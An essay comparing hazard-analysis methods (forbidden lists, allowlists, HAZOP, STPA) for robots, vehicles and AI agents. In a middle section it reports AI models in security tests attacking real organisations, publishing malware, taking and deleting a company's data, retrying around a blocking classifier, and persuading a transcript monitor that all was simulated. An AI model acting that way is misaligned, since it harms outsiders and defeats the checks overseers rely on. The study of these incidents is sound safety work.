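The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the collision required harder braking than its design allowed. It suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had introduced this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The system then sounded a warning and began a plan to slow down gradually, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The immediate hazard was therefore an omission, because the system did not command the brakes in time.

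Several decisions behind the crash were defensible on their own. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Together with the suppressed braking, these decisions left one person as the main protection in an emergency.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It judged that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber had a written rule that strictly forbade operators to use mobile devices while driving. The rule covered this exact hazard, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the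 video from the cameras facing the operators.

A scheme of object classes differs from a forbidden list, but in both, designers choose which cases to describe and leave the rest to a default. Uber's system assumed that an unknown object would not move, and a forbidden list permits whatever it does not mention. Both defaults are dangerous when the missing case is hazardous. Adding the rule "do not hit pedestrians" would not have saved Herzberg, because the system did not recognise her as a pedestrian.

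Jaywalking was not hard to foresee. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators said they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it. People at Uber knew about the hazard, but the software was not designed to account for it. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it could predict jaywalking, keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. This shows that the engineers could handle the hazard once they had identified it, but it does not show that a particular method of analysis would have led them to it beforehand.

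### A simulation with real targets

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's assessment, published in September, covers four incidents. In each, a model had to retrieve a secret from the systems of a fictional organisation. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Its instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

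Actions that the tests permitted reached outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. In both cases the hazard depended on whether the target was real or simulated. A ban on breaking into systems would have defeated the purpose of the tests, but allowing it without restriction left outsiders exposed. The instructions did not cover real targets because the testers believed none were within reach.

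In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they pursued the task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly said so at only 1% of its steps. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack.

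Anthropic then replayed parts of the runs with explicit rules added. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope came immediately before its decision. It stopped in 55% when one turn separated the reminder from the decision, in 40% when three turns did, and never without a reminder. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays, but in 23% after a notice that access was not permitted, and in none after a more forceful note from the operator. Both models responded to written rules, but Mythos 5 responded less as its own activity pushed the rule further back.

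Rules did not guarantee that models would stay within scope. Anthropic also built a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In other simulated tests, a model argued that publishing a package to a software registry did not really count as attacking the registry.

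Anthropic also tested a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in some of its products. When the classifier blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried something similar and was blocked again. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, although nobody had given the model an explicit goal with penalties attached. Its variations were fairly simple, and Anthropic expects that the classifier would generally have stopped it. In the run of an internal research model, the classifier would have blocked only 7% of actions, compared with 66% for Mythos 5. The classifier had been instructed not to block ordinary exercises, and Anthropic suspects that this exception let through hazardous actions because the run looked too much like an exercise.

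Two of the models tried to stop after losing their targets. An early version of Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. When the internal research model was given a clear way to end the task without penalty, it used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. A list of forbidden actions would not have provided this way to end the task.

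### The case for lists

Despite these gaps, lists have practical advantages over analysis and judgement. They take little work to write and update. A developer who learns of an incident in the morning can forbid the action that caused it by the afternoon, without first modelling the whole system.

Lists are also easy to audit. Kuhn and colleagues describe a system that bases a user's permissions on her role in the organisation, which is simpler than attribute-based control. They acknowledge that critics find it inflexible in rapidly changing settings, but it lets an organisation review what each person may do, which is critical for working out its exposure to risk. Someone auditing an agent can likewise read 30 forbidden actions in a few minutes, but would need much longer to check 640 judgements about actions in context.

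An agent cannot persuade a program that looks for a forbidden command, because the program does not consider the agent's reasons. By contrast, one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read reasoning in which Mythos 5 insisted that everything was simulated, and about 50% when that reasoning was removed. Tsai and Bagdasarian use a language model to write their policies but enforce them with ordinary code, so instructions hidden in an email cannot influence the enforcement decision.

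Finally, software can enforce a list while the agent is running, whereas a hazard analysis prevents nothing until somebody turns its findings into a check or a design change. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A network block is a crude prohibition because it applies regardless of what the model is trying to do, but it would have been enough here. The exercises did not need the internet, so the block would not have interfered with them.

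### Allowlists and their costs

An allowlist names the permitted actions, and the system refuses everything else or sends it for approval. This deals with many unforeseen substitutes, because an action that nobody thought of is not on the list. Yudkowsky's article similarly ends by recommending that an AI work within approved categories of strategy instead of an ever-growing space of possibilities minus a few forbidden ones.

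A static allowlist can make an agent less useful. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested language models that manage computer networks. In 30 cases, the model had to make a high-impact change that was already approved. A static allowlist blocked all 30 changes, while a policy gate that takes account of approvals allowed them all. Blocking these changes did not improve safety, because they were legitimate.

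Restrictions can also hinder an agent on tasks that remain possible. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents with and without a strict security policy on 82 tasks that had a known solution under that policy. Under the policy, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 72.4% to 58.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 82.5% to 79.3%. The cost of running each agent rose by about a fifth to a quarter. Some models evidently find permitted routes much more readily than others, so how much a restriction hinders an agent depends partly on the agent itself.

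An allowlist still leaves the gaps that arise from context, order and omission. If it includes "turn off the stove", it permits the robot to do so but doesn't require it. For the refund, even the most restrictive workable allowlist would let the assistant read transactions and send money, so it could send any amount to anyone.

To narrow that gap, Tiffany and colleagues have a language model write a policy for each request before the agent reads any outside material. The policy specifies permitted sequences of calls and can tie a payment to the transactions the agent has just read. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without restrictions. Assuming an attacker fully controlled the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in one set of tests and 62–85% in another with longer tasks. In the longer tasks, they stopped about twice as many attacks as allowlists of tools did.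 However, the system does not check whether the user's request is itself harmful or names the wrong file to delete, and a vague request produces a broad policy that may permit harmful calls.

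## HAZOP: searching a design for deviations

Forbidden lists, allowlists and policies written for a single request can only cover hazards that somebody has already thought of. HAZOP is a systematic way to identify hazards. A team goes through a design piece by piece and asks what would happen if that piece departed from what its designers intended.

### The procedure

A HAZOP team usually includes people who designed the system, people who will operate it, and a leader who is independent of the design. The team begins by dividing a drawing or description of the design into elements, such as the pipes and vessels of a chemical plant. They state each element's purpose and list its attributes, which are the properties that matter to that purpose. A pipe's attributes include flow, temperature and pressure.

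The team then pairs every attribute with every guide word. A common set has 11 guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. "Flow" with "reverse" suggests that the product runs backwards, and "temperature" with "more" suggests overheating. Both are deviations, meaning that some part of the system departs from what its design intends. The team skips meaningless pairings, such as "reverse temperature". For each meaningful deviation, it records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends a change if the safeguards look inadequate. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes the guide words as a way to stimulate ideas and start discussion, so the results depend on who is on the team.

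The same questions apply to a single step in the kitchen. Suppose the household robot is designed to turn off the burner when the food is cooked.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The robot leaves the burner on | The pan catches fire |
| Part of | It turns the burner down but not off | The pan slowly boils dry |
| Reverse | It turns the burner up | The oil overheats |
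| Other than | It turns the wrong knob | The first burner stays on and a second one lights |
| As well as | It also turns off the oven | The food in the oven stays raw |
| Early | It turns the burner off before the chicken is cooked | Someone gets food poisoning |
| Late | It folds the laundry first | The fire starts before the robot returns |

The first row is the omission that a list of forbidden actions cannot contain. A HAZOP team does not have to think of it unprompted, because the team applies "no" to every step the design requires. The team still has to realise that an unattended burner could start a fire.

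A team that applies G guide words to E elements, each with about A attributes, must consider roughly E × A × G deviations. For example, seven guide words and 20 elements with three attributes each give 420 deviations. This number grows much more slowly than the 2^k contexts that k yes-or-no features produce, because the team considers one deviation at a time and assumes that everything else goes as intended (and that the intended design is itself safe). A medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, still needs about 40 meetings.

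### A walking aid with a low battery

In a chemical plant, the attributes are mostly physical quantities that engineers already measure. The attributes are less obvious when a robot helps a person out of a chair, and Guiochet considers this one of the main difficulties in applying HAZOP. His solution, HAZOP-UML, takes the attributes from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), software engineers' standard notation for describing what a system does. The elements are the tasks the robot performs, the messages that pass between it and people, and its changes from one operating mode to another. A message can be a spoken command or a push on a handle.

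One of the robots he analysed, MIRAS, is a motorised walking frame for people in elderly care who have trouble with balance and orientation. It helps them stand up, walk and sit down, and monitors their health. Standing up has nine conditions. Four must hold at the start, including that the robot is in front of the patient. Two must hold at the end, and three must hold throughout, including that the patient keeps hold of both handles. Applying six guide words to each condition gives 54 possible deviations.

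One starting condition is that the battery has enough charge to help the patient up and, later, to help her sit down again. The analysis includes these two rows for it, shown here as columns:

| | "No" | "Other than" |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The charge is too low, but the robot starts the task | The charge is sufficient, but the robot registers it as too low |
| Effect on the task | The robot stops while the patient is standing up or walking | The robot refuses to start |
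| Effect on the patient | She loses her balance or falls | She is confused |
| Possible causes | Hardware or software failure, or an error in the specification | The same |
| Recommendation | Calculate the worst-case power consumption beforehand, and rely on the lowest estimate of the charge | None |

The analyst added that if the robot stops while the patient is rising, she will most probably fall back onto the seat. The outcome might be worse if it stops while she is walking.

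The danger here is that the battery runs out while a frail person is leaning on the robot. No list of dangerous objects would contain this hazard, though one might include batteries because they can give a shock or catch fire. The recommendation leads to a conditional rule that the robot may start only if the lowest estimate of its charge covers the worst case. Banning the action would not help, since the robot exists to help people stand. The "other than" column also shows that HAZOP can identify over-blocking, although the analyst judged that an unnecessary refusal would do no harm in this case.

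### Three robots

Guiochet reports results from MIRAS and from two research projects, PHRIENDS and SAPHARI, on factory robots that have an arm on a mobile base and work near people. For each robot, one analyst drew the diagrams and had specialists check them, including hospital doctors for MIRAS. The analyst then worked through the deviations alone, a second trained person revised the work, and the specialists reviewed the resulting hazards and recommendations.

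| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on tasks | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Deviations analysed | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations interpreted | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Interpreted deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards found | 21 | 16 | 28 |

The deviation counts combine the analyses of tasks and messages. For MIRAS, the analyst also examined 215 deviations in the robot's changes of mode, 161 of which led to recommendations. An "interpreted" deviation is one that the analyst judged meaningful enough to analyze. The totals closely fit the rule of multiplication. For instance, SAPHARI's 2,520 deviations consist of six for each condition and 18 for each message.

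Each study took less than half a person-month. If half a person-month is ten eight-hour days, the SAPHARI analyst averaged under two minutes per deviation. ICI's phenol study took about 150 person-days, but the plant was a much larger system. Guiochet argues that one analyst can do most of the analysis because the diagrams capture what the specialists know. The analyst records any assumptions for the specialists to confirm.

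The share of deviations that the analysts interpreted ranged from 45% for PHRIENDS to 6% for SAPHARI. Guiochet describes the three projects as similar in complexity, so much of the difference may reflect the analysts' judgement. The SAPHARI analyst interpreted the fewest deviations but recorded the most hazards. Many rows lead to the same hazard, so the length of a HAZOP table is a poor measure of how many hazards it identifies. For MIRAS, a fall caused by the robot came up 51 times in the analysis of tasks and another 37 times in the analysis of messages.

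HAZOP-UML does not cover electrocution or explosion, because existing machine standards already do. These are also the hazards that a list handles best. The diagrams also omit conditions around the robot, such as lighting, which can change both the deviations and their consequences. An analyst may therefore overlook a dark corridor for the same reason that a list's author overlooks a wet floor.

### Guide words against less structured methods

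For MIRAS, Guiochet compared HAZOP-UML with a preliminary hazard analysis, which tries to list a system's hazards before its detailed design exists. A safety analyst and robotics specialists produced the preliminary list in a workshop. It contained six of the 16 hazards in the final list, while HAZOP-UML found all 16.

The workshop's six hazards all involved the robot's direct effect on the patient's body: a fall due to imbalance, a loss of balance without a fall, a fall from the robot's seat, a collision, trapped clothes or limbs, and fatigue. Three of the ten hazards it missed were failures to act. The robot might not raise an alarm after a fall or when the patient had a physiological problem, or it might keep moving when it should have switched to a safe mode. The workshop also missed that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

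The result favours HAZOP-UML, but less strongly than 16 hazards against six suggests. The total counts only hazards that at least one method found, and the workshop found none that HAZOP-UML missed, so HAZOP-UML was bound to score 16 out of 16. The comparison also covers only one robot. Guiochet says that modelling every scenario of use significantly improved the analysis, so some of the advantage may have come from the diagrams rather than the guide words. If the analyst already knew the workshop's results, it is also unsurprising that HAZOP-UML found the same six hazards.

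Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues (2015), in *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases*, isolated the effect of guide words better, although they studied ordinary software rather than hazards. Participants read descriptions of a program's normal operation and listed events that could interrupt it, such as missing data or an expired credit card. The researchers randomly assigned them to use HAZOP guide words or any method they liked. Everyone had 60 minutes and the same 156 steps to review. Each person's score was the number of events they found divided by the number that all participants together found in the steps that person reviewed.

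| | Events found without guide words | Events found with guide words | Steps per minute without guide words | Steps per minute with guide words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 students | 17% | 26% | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| 64 professionals | 15% | 19% | 1.77 | 1.04 |

Guide words made reviewers more thorough but much slower. Multiplying the averages suggests that people working without them found more events per minute, because they got through many more steps. That group's scores may have been raised by the fact that few people using guide words reached the later steps, so most of the known events there came from the group without them. The participants were also still learning the guide words. Guide words therefore seem worthwhile when missing something would be much worse than spending an extra day on analysis, as with a robot that holds up a patient. Even the best group missed about three-quarters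 of the known events on average, which is a good reason not to rely on an hour of one person's work.

A guide word that rarely finds anything can still be worth keeping. In the software experiments, "no" produced nearly half of the valid events, while "as well as" produced 0.4%, and Jurkiewicz and colleagues suggest merging it with "more". For PHRIENDS, the analyst applied "as well as" to the contents of messages 71 times and found only two deviations worth interpreting. But this guide word describes the calendar agent's leak from earlier, in which an email gave the coworkers the new meeting time as well as details of a medical appointment. A team that dropped "as well as" because it rarely helped with factory robots would lose the prompt most likely to expose that leak. Guiochet kept even the guide words that the PHRIENDS analyst had never used, because they might apply in special cases.

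### An unmanned vehicle on the hard shoulder

Road workers on German motorways often have a protective vehicle behind them to shield them from traffic. A project called aFAS set out to run this vehicle without a driver, following a lead vehicle along the hard shoulder at about 10 km/h. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, found that they could not use HAZOP unchanged, because the standard has no guide words for the particular tasks of an automated vehicle. They divided the vehicle's functions into skills and gave each type of skill its own keywords:

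- **Perception:** no, nonexistent, erroneous, too large and too small. The vehicle might detect an object that does not exist, for example.
- **Planning:** keywords for treating something relevant as irrelevant or the reverse, and for plans that conflict or are physically impossible. The vehicle might plan a turn that it cannot make.
- **Action:** absent, wrong, unattended, too large and too small. The vehicle might brake too weakly.

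Separate keywords help because these skills go wrong in different ways. The Uber car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg but failed to predict that she was crossing. A keyword about ignoring a relevant object comes closer to describing that error than "no detection" does.

The second change was to include the vehicle's surroundings. Failing to detect objects is harmless on an empty hard shoulder, so Bagschik and colleagues combined each malfunction with scenes that varied in road layout, traffic, weather and objects ahead. The vehicle had 16 functions with 37 possible malfunctions, and a database generated 5,328 events for each of the vehicle's four operating modes. It then removed events with more than one malfunction and events that could not happen or did not matter, such as failing to recognise an object where there was none. In the mode for following the lead vehicle, 377 events remained,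 and experts judged 170 of them hazardous. In one, the vehicle kept driving despite a person or animal in its path.

This method depends less on anyone imagining the right scene, but the designers still choose which features a scene can have. Bagschik and colleagues used very coarse categories, such as weather that is either within the vehicle's limits or outside them. They could not prove that their results were complete, and they expected significantly more events if they allowed two malfunctions at once.

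The project's full hazard analysis relied mainly on expert knowledge. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) describe group meetings that took several rounds to settle on 17 safety goals, even for a slow vehicle with few functions. They warn that expert knowledge alone might miss scenarios. They add that people must still assess each scenario by hand, even though the database generates them automatically.

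Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, applied the procedure of Stolte and colleagues to driverless delivery vans in a depot. They used only four guide words for each required function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. This produced eight hazards, all of them collisions with pedestrians, and six safety goals. One requirement is that a van must stop if it loses contact with the depot's computer for more than three seconds. They reasoned that a van moving at 15 miles per hour travels 10 metres in that time, which is as far as its sensors reach, but it would actually travel about 20 metres. The guide words would not reveal this error, because they prompt the analyst to ask what happens if the van fails to stop, not whether the three-second limit is correct.

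### Systems with learned components

Machine learning also makes HAZOP harder, because some of a system's behaviour comes from training data and not from a design that a team can divide up. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) propose a method called HILLS to address this. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. They considered such systems too complex for a single HAZOP, so they analysed this one at three levels: the whole vehicle, the process of developing the network, and the network's internal structure.

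| Level | Element | Deviation | Consequence | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | Data flow from camera to network | No action | The vehicle follows an erratic path | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Labelling the training data | Wrong label | The network's predictions are less accurate | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Extracting features from images | Wrong extraction | The network loses information from the image | Change how its layers condense the image |

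They also had to change the guide words. "Less", which for a chemical plant might mean too little water, now meant too little data. They added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that people cannot label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). "Perturbed" extends the search to deliberate attacks, such as poisoning the training data.

The development level is a clear improvement on an ordinary HAZOP, because an image mislabelled months earlier can send the vehicle off course while all of its hardware is working. The innermost level is less convincing, because a deviation is a departure from an intention, and nobody specifies what each layer of a neural network should extract as exactly as engineers specify the flow in a pipe. "Wrong extraction" may therefore mean little more than that the output was wrong. Qi and colleagues suggest that analysts can skip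 this level if remedies at the other two are enough. They also tried to trace causes from one level to another by matching guide words, but acknowledge that this works only if the analysts happen to choose the same words at each level.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends applying the guide words "no", "less" and "wrong" to a training dataset while its developers are still deciding what it should contain. This could reveal, for example, that the dataset has no pictures of pedestrians at night. The paper warns that the work is laborious and relies on expert judgement.

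*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapts SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to a robot called MammoBot. The robot's two arms support patients who cannot keep themselves in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients because of the radiation. A rule like AutoRT's ban on tasks involving humans would make this robot useless. SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Early" originally refers to a message that arrives too soon, but for MammoBot it also covers the robot moving before the patient is ready. Using SHARD alongside STPA, the researchers found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people or machines misreading the system's state, rather than from broken parts.

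For general-purpose AI models, the hardest part may be knowing which deviations to ask about. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) suggests taking them from model tests, field tests and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Analysts would reverse the usual order by first observing how a model goes wrong and then asking about those deviations in the next system that includes it. This would help most with kinds of misbehaviour that testers have already seen.

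In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply guide words to an agent's safety case, the documented argument and evidence that it is safe to deploy. In their scenario, a fictional robotics company wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They propose that whoever approves the agent should spend 90 minutes challenging its safety case with the guide words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". They have not yet tried this exercise.

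## STPA: deriving unsafe control actions from a system model

A HAZOP team can easily overlook a mistake in the designers' intention itself, such as the three-second limit for the delivery vans. STPA analysts do not assume the specified behaviour is safe.

Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps: defining losses and hazards, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and identifying loss scenarios. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at the driver's set speed but slows it behind slower traffic, is simple enough to take through all four. The analysis that follows is an invented example based on the handbook's templates, not a carmaker's own.

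### From a loss to a control loop

In the first step, analysts choose the losses and hazards. For the cruise control, the loss is death or serious injury, and the hazard is that the vehicle does not maintain a safe distance from nearby objects. Both come from the handbook's list for cars.

Leveson and Thomas want each hazard description to name the system, an unsafe condition and the losses that may follow. "Brake failure" does not qualify because it is only one possible cause, and analysts who start from it may overlook cases in which the brakes work. The description should not contain the word "unsafe", since it is meant to define what unsafe means. They suggest combining some hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because a longer list is hard to review.

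The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands, the processes they command and the feedback they receive. Controllers with more authority go nearer the top, so commands point down and feedback points up. In the car, the driver is above the cruise controller. She switches it on, sets the speed and can override it with the pedals, while a display shows her whether it is active. The cruise controller is above the engine and brakes, and it commands acceleration and braking. Wheel sensors give it the car's speed, and a radar gives it the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* presents a diagram of such a system that also includes the driver.

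Each controller has a control algorithm, which selects its commands, and a process model, which contains its assumptions about the state of the thing it controls. According to *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), a process model includes the current state, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that must hold among the system's variables. In a person, the process model is a mental model, while in a cruise controller it may be just a few stored numbers, such as a distance of 40 metres to the vehicle ahead and a closing speed of 5 metres per second.

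Analysts work out what feedback a controller needs by asking what information its responsibilities require. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it must detect skids, which it can do from the wheel speeds. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same brakes. An arrow shows only that a controller can send a command. Analysts do not assume that the controller will send it when needed, or that the command will be carried out.

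### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, analysts examine each command for unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard if the controller omits it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Leveson and Thomas consider these four types provably complete. The table applies them to the cruise controller's brake command.

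| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The cruise controller does not brake when the vehicle ahead is slowing and the gap is about to fall below the safe distance |
| Provided | The cruise controller brakes hard when the lane ahead is clear and another vehicle is following closely |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The cruise controller brakes too late after the vehicle ahead starts to slow |
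| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The cruise controller releases the brakes while the car is still closing on a slower vehicle just ahead |

All four can lead to the same hazard, because a vehicle close behind also counts as a nearby object. The second type also includes commands of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too gently. The fourth type applies only to commands that have a duration. If the design used separate commands to start and stop braking, analysts would record the fourth row as a "stop braking" command that came too early.

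A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to one or more hazards. In the second row, the cruise controller (controller) provides (type) hard braking (command) when the lane ahead is clear and another vehicle is following closely (context), which leads to an unsafe distance (hazard).

This entry differs from one in a simple forbidden list mainly because it includes the context. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were always unsafe. In the earlier notation, the "provided" row describes hazardous cases of the form (a, c), and the "not provided" row describes cases of the form (¬a, c). The other two rows add timing and duration, which the notation leaves out.

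The context should be the true state of the world, whether or not the controller knows it. Leveson and Thomas warn against two mistakes in writing it. One is to give the result instead, as in "the controller brakes, resulting in a collision". Nobody can turn that into a rule, because it doesn't specify when braking is wrong. The other is to give the controller's belief, as in "the controller brakes when it wrongly believes that something is in the way". That belief is one possible cause of the unsafe action, and the analysis should leave room for others.

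Analysts record an unsafe control action even if a safeguard might prevent the harm, because STPA is a worst-case method. The driver could brake if the cruise controller did not, but she might react too late, as Uber's operator did in Tempe.

Inverting each row gives a constraint on the controller. The controller must brake when the vehicle ahead is slowing and the gap is about to become too small, and it must not brake hard when the lane ahead is clear and another vehicle is close behind.

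In the example Hawkins presents, the analysts applied the four types to the radar's data instead of the brake command. The radar might provide no data, report the wrong speed, report too late, or stop too soon. This data would normally count as feedback under the handbook, but Leveson and Thomas say confusing commands with feedback rarely affects the results much. Analysts examine missing and late feedback in the fourth step anyway.

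### When every part works and the controller is wrong

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might not have the intended effect. Leveson and Thomas direct analysts to look for causes in the controller, its feedback, the path its commands take, and the process it controls. If a car fails to slow down, for example, the software may have responded too slowly, snow may have covered the radar, a wire to the brakes may have broken, or the tyres may have slid on ice.

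Some scenarios involve no failure. Suppose a driver sets her cruise control to 100 km/h and comes up behind a van travelling at 70. The cruise controller slows her car to match. When the road bends, the van leaves the radar's beam, which points straight ahead. The radar correctly reports that its beam is empty. The controller's designers specified that an empty beam means a clear lane, so the software updates its process model accordingly and accelerates. The van then slows for the bend, but the controller does not brake, and the gap falls below the safe distance.

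Every component did what its designers specified, but the process model was wrong. The scenario leads to a more specific constraint, that the controller must not treat a vehicle's disappearance from the radar beam as evidence that the lane is clear. Engineers could satisfy it by holding the car's speed in bends, fitting a wider radar or using the steering angle to predict where the van has gone. Without the scenario, they might think they had already met the general requirement to brake in time, because their software does so whenever the radar detects the van.

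According to Leveson and Thomas, a process model can go wrong in four ways. The controller may receive false feedback, misinterpret or ignore correct feedback, receive it late or not at all, or need feedback that the design does not provide. In their example of misinterpretation, the aircraft's measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The brake controller may then treat the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake while it is still rolling down the runway.

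An Airbus A320 crashed in Warsaw in September 1993 after a related error. Thomas (2018) says the aircraft's software worked as designed. The software detected a landing by two signs: a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed in a crosswind with one side touching down first, and its wheels slid over water on the runway. The wheel brakes were unavailable for four seconds and reverse thrust for nine, by which time the aircraft had used 1,525 metres of a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later reduced the load threshold to 2 tons.

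Leveson and Thomas explain that reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, so designers have the software prevent pilots from using it until the aircraft is on the ground. This is a conditional prohibition that someone might add to a forbidden list. The software enforced it, but its process model wrongly represented the aircraft as still in flight.

The Mars Polar Lander had the opposite error in its process model, which recorded a landing while the craft was still in the air. *An STPA Primer* concludes that software can be perfectly reliable and implement its requirements exactly, yet be unsafe because the requirements call for unsafe behaviour.

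Hawkins considers finding such scenarios the hardest part of STPA because it relies heavily on engineering knowledge and experience. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure in which analysts fill in a sentence for each kind of cause. One sentence for the lander describes the thruster controller shutting off the thrusters in the air even though the landing signal correctly showed that the lander had not landed. Analysts then ask why the controller might do that and what would prevent it. One answer is to require that the software never shut off the thrusters without an active landing signal. The real software lacked that requirement, and a safety assessment based on component failures had overlooked the omission. Thomas reports that the procedure often reveals previously unknown flaws, although its extra steps and rules take longer to teach.

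Leveson and Thomas also advise against reducing scenarios to a list of single causes, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", because analysts may then miss combinations like the one in Warsaw. To include deliberate attacks, analysts also ask at each point in the loop whether an adversary could cause the problem, for example by faking the feedback or blocking the command.

### How the analysis grows

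The number of entries rises quickly even for a small system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions. If every control action can be unsafe in all four ways, there are 20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions. If every unsafe control action has one scenario for each of the four places where a cause can lie, there are 80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios. At ten minutes each, the scenarios alone would take more than 50 hours.

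In the example from Raeisdanaei and colleagues, each additional command adds four unsafe control actions and 16 scenarios, so the growth is proportional, although they describe it as potentially exponential. Real totals can be lower, because some types of unsafe control action do not apply to a given command, or higher, because others apply in several contexts. For the automatic brake command on an aircraft, the handbook lists 13 unsafe control actions instead of four. Hawkins cites an analysis that identified more than 1,000 causal factors for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane.

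This volume is easier to manage because every scenario leads to a hazard, and every hazard to a loss. A team can therefore deal with the entries that threaten lives before those that threaten only customer satisfaction. Analysts can also begin with a coarse diagram and add detail only where they need it. For example, they can represent two pilots as one flight crew and individual switches as a general command to climb.

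Raeisdanaei and colleagues also tested whether a language model could draft the entries. They gave GPT-4o the handbook's diagram of the aircraft's brakes, along with losses, hazards and examples, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

The scenarios were less useful than that score suggests. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. One, for example, described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. Such scenarios may be correct, but they don't help in designing an aircraft's brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook in training. Their scores measure how many of the drafts were acceptable but not how many important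 entries the model left out, and those omissions matter more in a search for hazards.

### A control structure for an autonomous ship

A control structure is harder to draw for a machine that is still being designed than for a car that already exists. Earlier STPA studies of autonomous ships mostly relied on simplified diagrams, and one research team said that its diagram was a major source of uncertainty in its results. In *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure*, Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020) therefore concentrated on STPA's second step, drawing the control structure. They assumed that software would take over the jobs of a conventional ship's crew and used existing knowledge of those jobs to work out what the software would need.

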